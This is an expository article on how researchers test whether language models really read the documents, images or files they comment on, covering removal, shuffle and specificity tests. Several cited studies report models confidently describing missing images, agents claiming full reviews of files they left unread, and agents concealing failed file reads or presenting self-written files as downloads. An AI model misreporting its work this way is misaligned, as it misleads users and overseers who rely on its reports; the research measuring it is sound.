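# Testing whether a model actually engaged with the document it comments on

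## What it means for a comment to depend on a document

People now ask language models to comment on long documents, such as a research paper before publication, a contract before signature, or code before release. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Because it has been trained on enormous amounts of other text, it can write a fluent, well-organised comment even without the document. Researchers have therefore built tests to separate comments that draw on the document from comments that only appear to. The difference matters most to people who rely on the comment instead of reading the document, since they can't easily tell when the model hasn't read it.

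### Context and prior knowledge

A model can draw on prior knowledge and context. Prior knowledge is what it learned in training, when many small adjustments to its parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model) made it better at predicting text. Context is what it receives with a particular request: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any text or images. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls these parametric and contextual knowledge.

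Software splits the context into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. To write, the model uses its parameters to compute from the whole context how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and the model computes again. Every word of a comment therefore depends on both prior knowledge and context, and nothing in the finished text shows which contributed more.

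When a document contradicts what a model has memorised, the model may follow either one. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that opened with a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. Wording mattered at least as much. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course" shifted the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. The study used fairly small models and one-line facts, and Augenstein points out that such direct conflicts are rare in documents retrieved from the real world. But Augenstein also reports in the same lecture that models are less faithful to long contexts, and people most want help with long documents.

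### Dependence

A comment depends on a document if changing the document would have changed the comment in a corresponding way. For example, if a comment objects to a dropout rate of 33 percent, the objection should disappear when the document reports 2 percent instead. This definition of engagement doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model, and it applies equally well to human readers.

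A comment depends on a document only if changing the document's content would change the comment in a matching way. Other changes don't count, because a model's output varies anyway. The same request made twice usually produces two different wordings, and a new heading style in the document can slightly change the comment's wording. A grounded comment depends on the document in this sense, while a generic comment would fit many documents about equally well.

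Dependence is also a matter of degree. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) compares reviews by five models with 6,495 expert reviews of machine-learning papers, using graphs of the entities that each review mentions. Human reviews of weak papers had 50 percent more nodes than human reviews of good papers, while the difference for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 5.7 percent. Counting nodes is crude, but it is right to test dependence by varying the document and measuring how much the comment changes.

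Whether a comment depends on a document is separate from whether it is true. "The sample could be larger" is true of nearly every study, so it doesn't depend on any particular one. A comment can also depend closely on a document and get it wrong. *TADDLE* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting deficient AI-written reviews, gives the example of a reviewer who reverses the trend in a key figure, an error that still depends on the figure. Fabrication means stating as found in the document something that is not there. It differs from misreading because nothing in the document accounts for it.

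A comment can also be useful without depending on the document. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on papers by 308 researchers, and 57.4 percent of the researchers found the comments helpful or very helpful. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as human reviewers did. Such a request may well help an author, but so may a checklist, which doesn't depend on the paper. Liang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether each comment was specific to the paper it addressed.

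Then there is the question of whether an AI wrote the comment, which gets most of the public attention and settles very little here. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, counted pointers to numbered figures in reviews of 50 conference papers. Human reviews averaged 0.5, those by Llama 4 Scout 0.3, and those by GPT-5 29.8. A perfect detector of AI text would put the two models in one pile, although their reviews have almost nothing in common on this measure. (Pointers are weak evidence in their own right. *TADDLE* has a category for reviews that invoke figures and formulas with no substance behind them.)

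### How a comment arises without reading

Models sometimes comment on files they never received. In *Improving Trust*, an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, a musician describes sending ChatGPT a message about a new recording and forgetting to attach it. ChatGPT replied with a detailed critique of the melody, vocals and production. Researchers have found models similarly describing images they were not given.

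Part of a file can go missing as well. *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025), from the University of Virginia, describes a test in which a user uploaded a Word file with margin comments about a cat and her toys, and asked for edits that followed them. GPT-5.2 had said it could read such comments, but its edits were about dogs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request, so the comments could be extracted from the file. These are single cases and don't show how often this happens. They do show that a file name in the chat window is weak evidence that the model can read everything in the file. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* contains a similar warning that a user may be able to attach a recording that the selected model cannot transcribe.

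The software may also cut long documents short. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, when a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens, only the first 110,000 enter the context. The rest goes into a search index, from which the software fetches passages that match a search phrase. This works well for finding the rule on early retirement in a staff manual. A request to comment on the whole manual gives the search much less to match, and OpenAI warns of trouble with summaries of very large documents.

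Agents, which are models that open files and run commands on their own, can skip some of the material even when all of it fits in their context window. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on five file-review tasks that fitted into every model's context window. The agent left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

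The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, so 67.9 percent is not an estimate of the rate for everyday work. The results for planted errors, which Smyth and colleagues inserted into the files and recorded for scoring, bear more directly on dependence. Agents reported a planted error 83.2 percent of the time when all the evidence for it had entered the context, and 1.8 percent of the time when some or all of it had not, so guessing rarely worked.

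With many documents, though, a model can produce a plausible comment by guessing from the title. In 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the web address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary, although the site blocks ChatGPT from opening its pages. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, describes the result as entirely invented, and as a new case of an old habit, guessing a page's contents from its address. A research paper gives a model much more to guess from. Its abstract supplies the question, the method and the main result in a couple of hundred words, and a model can expand those into pages of informed-sounding commentary. One would expect a model working this way to complain that the paper lacks something that is actually in its appendix, which is another error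 on TADDLE's list.

A model can summarise a well-known work without being given the text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 famous books, once from the full text and once from the title and author alone. Language models acting as judges then compared the summaries for completeness. On average they preferred the summaries written from the full text. But for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* they clearly preferred what Gemini wrote without the text, and for *Ulysses* they preferred the summaries written from memory in most combinations of writer and judge. A good summary of *Hamlet* is therefore no evidence that the model was given the play. When Fu and colleagues supplied the text, they told the models to ignore what they remembered, but a model may not follow that instruction.

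The easiest way to comment on a document without engaging with it is to make a stock remark. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) ranks the complaints in model-written critiques of articles by frequency, with lack of empirical evidence at the top (181 times) and lack of a clear research question and hypotheses further down (67). Fichtl and colleagues searched for phrases that suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as a call for comparison with more recent work. Each phrase appeared in Llama's reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 papers, and in GPT-5's reviews of 0 to 8. No phrase occurred more than 14 times in 192 human reviews. Some of those papers surely did need the comparison, but the models would have made the remark whether or not they did.

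### Five levels of dependence

An invented example helps to sort these cases. A company publishes a 30-page report on a 24-week trial of a tablet for knee pain, in which 120 patients were given the tablet and 120 a placebo. In the abstract, the authors claim success because pain fell significantly more with the tablet. On page 9, they mention that they analysed only the patients who finished. A table on page 22 lists the 80 of the 240 patients who dropped out, 58 from the tablet group and 22 from the placebo group.

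A comment on this report may depend on nothing in it, or on its topic, its title and abstract, details in the body, or relations between distant parts.

The comment "The study addresses an important question, but a larger sample and a fuller discussion of limitations would strengthen it" depends on nothing in the document. If it were moved to a study of crop yields, no reader would notice that it was written about a different paper.

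A comment on a painkiller trial might read, "Placebo responses in pain trials are often large, so the authors should explain how they kept patients from guessing which tablet they had." This comment is sensible and sounds expert, but it depends only on the paper's topic. It draws on prior knowledge about pain trials and would suit any other trial of a painkiller.

"The greater fall in pain at 24 weeks is encouraging. The authors should follow patients for longer to see whether the benefit lasts." Every detail in this comment is in the abstract. The praise shows that the comment doesn't depend on the rest of the paper, because it repeats the authors' claim of success and would read the same whether the table on page 22 listed two dropouts or two hundred.

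"According to the table on page 22, 80 of 240 patients left early. The authors should explain why these patients left." This comment depends on a detail in the body of the paper. The abstract doesn't mention the number 80, and if the table gave a different number, the comment should change too. But the same reviewer could still congratulate the authors on their result without ever connecting it to the patients who left.

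A comment on a drug trial might read, "The abstract's claim is based on the patients who finished (page 9), but nearly half of those taking the tablet dropped out (page 22). If they left because it did not help them, its advantage over placebo may come from excluding them." This comment depends on the abstract, page 9 and page 22 together. If the analysis had included every patient who started, or if the two groups had lost equal numbers, the objection would have to change or be dropped.

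The levels describe what a comment draws on, but its wording can make it seem to depend on the document more or less than it does. A model that never received the report might write, "The authors should check whether dropouts biased the result." Many pain trials lose patients, so the remark happens to apply here and looks like a comment from someone who had seen the table. A fabricated sentence about "the 12 percent dropout rate on page 17" looks even more specific, though it draws on nothing in the report. Conversely, a careful reader of all 30 pages may have only a generic remark to make, so one generic comment does not prove that its author skipped the document. Judging engagement usually requires several comments, or responses to the same request under different conditions.

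Researchers test for dependence in several ways, each with limits. In a removal test, the model writes the comment without the document. This shows how much it can write from prior knowledge, but a comment it could have written without the document may still have come from reading it. A shuffle test, which pairs comments with the wrong documents, detects generic comments but misses those that use only the abstract. A counterfactual edit, such as changing a number in the table on page 22, comes closest to the definition of dependence, but each edit tests only one part of the document. Long-reading benchmarks measure what a model can do with prepared material, which may be more than it did with the report at hand. Tracing a comment back to a passage can show that the passage supports the comment, but not whether the model used it.

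## Tests that remove the document or most of it

In a removal test, a researcher collects a model's answers to a set of requests with the documents attached, then sends the same requests, word for word, without the documents or with only a small part of each. The researcher scores both sets of answers by the same standard. Any quality that remains in the second set must have come from prior knowledge, clues in the request, or luck rather than from the missing material.

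The test can measure how often the model points out that something is missing and, when it doesn't, how good its answer is. These need separate scores because a model can invent a document and still happen to give the right answer.

Researchers first used removal to test benchmarks rather than models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. If a benchmark measures reading, a model that receives the questions without the passages should do little better than chance. Researchers call that model's score a partial-input baseline. When the baseline comes close to the score of a model that also receives the passages, the benchmark is rewarding something other than reading. Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton raised this concern in the title of their 2018 paper, *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*

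Benchmarks about images also need to be tested with the images removed. MMMU-Pro is a set of 1,730 multiple-choice questions with images from 30 academic subjects. It draws on an older benchmark but leaves out the questions that text-only models could solve. Models can still answer nearly half of the remaining questions without seeing the images.

### Questions about missing images

That result comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which ran removal tests on models that accept images as well as text. The researchers first sent the models 200 questions about images with no image attached. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. An answer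 that did neither counted as a mirage, the researchers' word for a confident description of an image the model never received.

The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time. The invented details were specific and differed between models. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a crowd photograph that didn't exist.

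The wording of the request made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. Such an instruction implies that there is evidence to look at, even though it might seem like a safeguard. The models produced fewer mirages on their public chat pages than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but the rate rose to a similar level when the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment.

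The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model invented diseases more often, including some that require urgent action, such as heart attack and melanoma. The request stated that one image was attached, so the experiment imitates a failed upload more closely than a user forgetting to attach anything.

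Asadi and colleagues next measured how many benchmark questions models could get right without the images. They ran four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. For each pairing of model and benchmark they calculated a ratio:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9 percent, compared with 76.0 percent with images. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63 percent. On average, the four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

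These ratios include lucky guesses, so they look more alarming than they should. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its ratio from 63 to 45 percent. The same correction is possible for MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) and MicroVQA (microscope images), which have five options per question.

| GPT-5.1 on | Random picking | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Ratio with chance subtracted |
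|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

Chance matters most for VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing earns 50 percent. Subtracting chance also weakens one of the headline findings, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. Above chance, GPT-5.1 gets 22.9 points on MMMU-Pro from the text and 28.1 from the images. It still gets about half of its above-chance accuracy on these three benchmarks without images, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding.

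In *Mirage*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Some of its explanations of what the X-rays showed were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

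We can learn very little about radiology from this result. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and options are phrased. Nothing suggests that the radiologists had studied such questions. If a model can come first on a benchmark this way, no score on it can establish that a model reads X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the table than when the image was removed without telling the model. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the announcement in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model proceeding as if it had an image picks up patterns in the question that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing. They present this as an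 inference, and the announcement also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two requests differed in more than one way.

A removal test that tells the model the material is missing can underestimate what the model can produce without it. Benchmark builders have often used this kind of test to filter out questions that don't need the image. For comments on documents, the better control is to send the ordinary request without the file.

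### Not needing an image and not using one

A mirage score of 75 percent shows that a model can answer many of the questions without the image. It doesn't show that the model ignores images three-quarters of the time, because the model might use the image when it has one and rely on the wording of the questions only when it doesn't. Similarly, a model could mention dropouts in the knee-pain trial whether or not it had seen the table on page 22.

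Asadi and colleagues' own data show that models do use images, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming otherwise. From each of the three benchmarks in the table, they deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. A model that ignored images would still get most of these wrong. With the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 67.1 percent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions and 41.1 percent of those from MedXpertQA-MM, so the images clearly helped.

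On MicroVQA, by contrast, GPT-5.1 got 15.4 percent of the remaining questions right and the two Gemini models got 22 to 23 percent, which is about what random guessing would achieve. Accuracy alone can't show whether the models ignored the microscope images or used them and misread them.

To show that a model ignores an input it has, a researcher needs something like a counterfactual edit, which changes the input instead of removing it. For example, the researcher could replace an X-ray of a broken wrist with one of a healthy wrist and keep the question the same. If the answers stay the same over many such swaps, the model isn't using the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues suggest an easier test, which compares a model's answers with and without the image. Matching answers can raise the suspicion that the model ignores the image, but it may use the image when it has it and reach the same answer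 another way when it doesn't.

For comments, a removal test is most informative when removing the document makes the comment worse. If a model given the knee-pain report objects that nearly half the tablet group dropped out, and a model without the report never does, the objection came from the report.

### Missing text and missing files

Text, like images, can be missing from an input without warning, and whether a model says so depends partly on the required answer format. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions that could not be answered from the input. Forty of the inputs were social-media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and the models were asked how people were reacting.

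Each model answered in three formats. One was ordinary prose, and the other two were forms in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can process. In one form, the model could leave any field empty or mark it "insufficient evidence". In the other, it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name some themes and supply a representative quote.

GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 98 percent of the prose trials and in every trial where the form offered a way to decline. When all the form's fields were required, it made up a public mood in all 40 trials.

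That last figure partly reflects the design. The form had no place for an honest answer, so a model had to either invent something or break the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Software that expects a completed form would fail on such a response, which may be why developers train models so hard to comply.

The form that allowed "insufficient evidence" is a fairer test, and most models did badly on it. All nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) invented answers in 60 to 100 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90 percent. But these ten models also invented answers in 65 to 100 percent of the prose trials. Usman argues that the form itself causes fabrication. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-5.5 but weak for models that also fabricated often without the form.

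A smaller experiment with customer-support tickets shows which fields lead a model to invent answers. The tickets recorded details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included no transcript of the customer's call. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but in the quotation field it wrote each time that no quotation was available. (The paper's abstract says that the model quotes customers it never heard, but the field-by-field results contain no such quotations.) The three Claude models invented nothing. All four models filled in every field correctly when they had the transcript, so the refusals weren't due to general caution.

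Forms for reviewing papers often combine a comment box with scores on a fixed scale. If the pattern carries over to these forms, a model that wasn't given the paper could say so in the comment box and still enter a 3 for originality. A warning in the instructions may not prevent this. Usman found that forbidding the models to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39 to 4 percent, but made no difference on the required form for four of the six models tested. That test used only ten trials per model.

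The problem is different for agents because they fetch the material themselves and can fail. The agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues could have opened the files they left unread, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents that could not. They gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, tasks that depended on an attached file, and disabled the tools for reading it. On average, the agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2.

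Other versions of the task gave similar results. When the file opened but didn't contain the necessary information, agents failed to mention this in 76 percent of runs. When the right file was unreadable but a similarly named one was available, they answered from the wrong file without saying so in 54 percent of runs. When asked to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they wrote it themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download in 45 percent of runs. GPT-5 also often wrote a substitute file but, unlike the other models, labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues connect this with measures against deception that OpenAI had built into the model.

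In this study, "deception" means that the agent claims more success in its final report than the record of the run supports, whether or not it intended to mislead. In one run, the agent noted in its log that it had found no dose for a blood-thinning drug, then gave a specific dose in its answer.

Guo and colleagues also confirm that format matters, with a different kind of task. Many of their tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Dropping that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 95.0 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2, from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5, and from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructing the models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the three models still failed to report 25 to 50 percent of failures.

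Asking a model whether it can read something does not replace testing it. In *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents*, ChatGPT claimed it could read comments embedded in a Word file, but gave the user edits about dogs when the comments were about a cat. It said it couldn't read embedded comments only after the user challenged it and tried the same file again. Gemini 3 also claimed it could read them. It seemed not to at first, but appeared to succeed after the user objected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same claim, and it was true. The three claims sounded alike, and the user could tell them apart only because the user had written the comments.

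### Papers reduced to their abstracts

When a model comments on a research paper, it is more likely to rely only on the abstract than to be missing the file. Researchers can simulate this failure by giving a model only the title and abstract, then comparing its output with what it produces from the full text. Most have compared scores, because human scores exist for thousands of papers.

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, used 58 journal articles that a department at the University of Sheffield had rated internally on four levels. The ratings were private, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. GPT-4o, its smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times from the abstract and 30 times from the full text. The average scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and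 neither abstracts nor full texts gave consistently better results. The researchers conclude that the models were guessing rather than evaluating. But with only 58 articles, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the full text.

A larger comparison found a similar result. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to decide which of two papers is better from their titles and abstracts. They tested it on 634 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.409 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. DeepReview-14B, a model twice the size that works from full papers, reached 0.401. The two models also differed in their training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the input. It does show that a model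 given only titles and abstracts can rank papers about as well as one given the full text.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals, once from abstracts and once from full texts. The two sets of journal averages had a correlation of 0.99. However, averaging over thousands of articles hides differences between individual papers, and the comparison doesn't include human scores. Thelwall also found systematic shifts among individual articles. For instance, articles that mentioned patients tended to do relatively worse when the model had the full text. The body of a paper therefore had some effect on the scores, but nobody knows whether it made them more accurate.

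One study finds a steady gain from the full text. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which submissions would fall near a conference's acceptance threshold, so that organisers could send those papers an extra human reviewer. They had a model compare pairs from a set of 100 papers and build a ranking. They then counted how many of the papers it placed near the threshold were also near it in the human ranking.

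When the borderline group was a fifth of all papers, the overlap was about 40 percent from full papers and 30 percent from abstracts, against 20 percent by chance. When the group was half of all papers, the overlap was about 70 and 66 percent, against 50 by chance. Full papers gave a higher overlap than abstracts at every size tested, but in a set of 100 papers, the difference is about two papers in both of these cases.

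These studies conflict less than they first appear to. All of them are consistent with a small benefit from the full text, and none shows a large one. Langfeldt and colleagues offer several explanations for why the full text might not help more. The abstract of a published article summarises claims that have already passed peer review. Models may have trouble finding what matters in a long document and lean on its beginning and end. They may also draw wrong conclusions from the body, for instance by treating criticisms of earlier work as flaws in the paper itself.

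An accurate score is therefore weak evidence that a model read the paper. A score is a single number, and a model can predict it fairly well from features that tend to accompany good work. Phrases that claim novelty may be one such feature. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had ChatGPT score nearly 99,000 articles from their titles and abstracts, and articles with such phrases received slightly higher scores. Those articles may really have been more novel, but ChatGPT could not check this from the title and abstract. Kousha and Thelwall also cite experiments in which rewording only the abstract changed AI ratings of whole papers.

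A model that scored only abstracts would give the knee-pain report the same mark whether the trial had lost two patients or 80. If few papers in a large collection have a flaw that is missing from the abstract, the model's marks will still correlate well with those of experts who read the full papers. That correlation doesn't help someone who has to decide about one of the flawed papers.

A model's written comments are better evidence of whether it had the full document than its scores are. Two of the researchers in the Sheffield study read a sample of the reports and found that ChatGPT made no allowance for having only the abstract. It criticised one article for saying too little about its sample size, participants, data coding and validation of findings, all of which the full text described. Langfeldt and colleagues saw no such mistakes in the reports that ChatGPT wrote from full texts,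 even though its scores matched the department's ratings about equally well with the abstract or the full text.

The overall similarity between reports doesn't reveal it either. Langfeldt and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of each report as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. Two reports that GPT-4o wrote from the full text of the same article had an average similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the article. When one report came from the full text and the other from the abstract, the range was 0.89 to 0.97. This small difference doesn't show that the body of the paper hardly mattered, because reports that apply the same criteria in the same stock phrases will resemble each other whatever they are about. The study gives no figure for reports on different articles, so there is no way to tell whether 0.9 is high.

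## Measures of how specific a comment is to its document

A shuffle test compares comments across documents, which the Sheffield study did not do. Liang and colleagues ran the first large shuffle test on model-written comments, using 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. They had GPT-4 comment on every paper and measured how often its criticisms matched those of a human reviewer. Then they repeated the measurement with each set of GPT-4 comments paired with a human review of a different paper. If the comments were generic, they would match about as often after the swap.

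### Swapping the papers

GPT-4 also did most of the measuring. It listed the criticisms in each review, then matched those from the model with those from the human reviewer that made the same point. It rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10, and the researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher because people often disagreed with the lower-rated matches. To check the matching, three of the researchers judged 12,035 pairs of comments without seeing GPT-4's decisions. They agreed with 78 percent of GPT-4's matches, and GPT-4 had found 88 percent of the matches they identified.

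The measure of overlap is a hit rate:

hit rate = GPT-4 comments that match the human review ÷ all GPT-4 comments

| | GPT-4 and a reviewer of the same paper | GPT-4 and a reviewer of a different paper | Two human reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature family | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

For the Nature-family papers, the substitute paper came from the same journal and the same broad field, such as health sciences. For ICLR, it was any paper from the same year. More overlap remained for ICLR, probably because the conference covers one field and its reviewers often make the same complaints.

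Liang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's comments are specific to each paper, but readers were less convinced. In the survey of 308 researchers, only 31 percent rated the comments on their own papers as at least as specific as those of peer reviewers. In *MARG*, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) ran the same method on papers supplied by nine researchers, who rated 60 percent of its comments as generic.

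These results are compatible because a generic comment still matches after the swap only if the other paper's reviewer also made it. GPT-4 commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as human reviewers did. If it told every author to discuss the implications and no human reviewer did, that comment would match no human comment before or after the swap.

Suppose a model makes ten comments on a paper. Three are specific points that the human reviewer also raised, and seven are stock remarks that human reviewers never make. In the shuffle test, the hit rate drops from 30 percent to zero, which looks perfect even though 70 percent of the comments are generic. In the real data, 42 percent of GPT-4's comments on Nature-family papers matched no comment from the paper's human reviewers, so the shuffle test can't show whether those comments were specific.

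Matches can also be loose. D'Arcy and colleagues measured overlap with their own matching software, which rated how closely two comments were related and which of the two was more specific. In one pair it accepted, a reviewer complained that the datasets were too simple to be representative, while the model only asked for more datasets. When they tightened the requirement for either rating by one step, the overlap for Liang's method dropped sharply.

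A comment drawn from the abstract easily passes the shuffle test. Suppose a model and a human reviewer both ask whether the fall in knee pain lasts beyond 24 weeks. Their comments match, and the model's comment no longer matches when the researcher replaces the human review with one of an asthma trial. But the model could have written its comment from the abstract alone.

GPT-4's comments on the Nature-family papers also passed, even though it received only about half of a typical paper. The version that Liang and colleagues used had a small context window, so they gave it only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper's text, and these papers averaged 12,444 tokens.

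The test also can't distinguish a model that read the paper from one that remembers it from training. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by using papers from 2022 onwards, because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

### Picking the right document

A stricter test covers every comment, whether or not a human reviewer made the same point. A judge, either a person or a model, reads one comment and k similar documents, then picks the document the comment is about. Random guessing succeeds one time in k.

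For example, a researcher might mix the knee-pain report with nine other painkiller trials, so that k is 10. A model has written 20 comments on the report, and the judge picks the right document for 11 of them. Guessing would get two right on average, and five or more only about 4 percent of the time. To correct for luck, assume that the judge recognises a share s of the comments with certainty and guesses on the rest. The success rate p is then s + (1 − s)/k, which gives:

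s = (p − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here s is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 0.5, so about half of the comments identify the report.

Whether the judge can identify the report from a comment depends heavily on the other nine documents. A remark about placebo responses in pain trials would be enough if the others were studies of crop yields, but not if they were painkiller trials. A comment that uses only the abstract, such as praise for the fall in knee pain at 24 weeks, would still identify the report among painkiller trials, because the other abstracts are different. To catch such a comment, the researcher would need documents with the same abstract and different bodies. These rarely exist, so someone would have to make them by editing the report.

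A good comment will also look generic if the judge can't connect it to its document. Connecting a subtle objection to a table on page 22, for example, requires reading ten long documents carefully.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid that problem by having the judge compare two responses with each other instead of with the document. A model reads the pair and decides whether both responses are about the same source. Some pairs are real and others are shuffled, and the score is:

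share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1

A judge that recognises 80 percent of the real pairs and 70 percent of the shuffled ones scores 0.5. A judge that guesses scores 0 on average.

Robertson and Koyejo tried this on ten tasks, including translation, summarising and reviewing ICLR papers. For each task they had GPT-4o-mini imitate about 30 kinds of writer, some conscientious and others lazy or deliberately misleading. They then checked how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair in which one response was lazy or misleading, which would be 0.5 by chance. The method reached 0.70 to 0.77 on translation and summarising, but only 0.544 on peer review, where three rival methods fell below chance. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the difficulty to compression, since a paper is about 20 times as long as its review. Two honest reviewers can easily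 write about different things.

### Counting repeated sentences and generic remarks

Other measures are cheaper because they ignore the document and look only at the comments. Search engines have long used a formula called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in others. By that standard, a comment full of words such as "knee" and "placebo" looks specific. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, adapted the idea from words to whole sentences. Their measure, ITF-IDF, is high when a model's sentences rarely recur, either within a review or across reviews of different papers:

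ITF-IDF = (1/m) Σⱼ [ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ log(nⱼ/Oᵢⱼ) × log(m/Rᵢⱼ) ]

Here m is the number of reviews, one for each paper, and nⱼ is the number of sentences in review j. Oᵢⱼ is the number of times sentence i occurs in its own review, and Rᵢⱼ is the number of reviews that contain it. Both are soft counts, which add up similarity scores of 0.5 or more. Software scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, with 1 for identical sentences, so a sentence with no near-copies counts as 1 because it matches itself.

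In a set of 20 reviews of 30 sentences each, a sentence that resembles nothing else contributes log(30) × log(20), or 10.2 with natural logarithms. A stock remark might have a similarity of 0.8 with a sentence in 15 of the other reviews. Its R is then 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, and it contributes log(30) × log(20/13), or 1.5. A review with 15 sentences of each kind scores 5.8.

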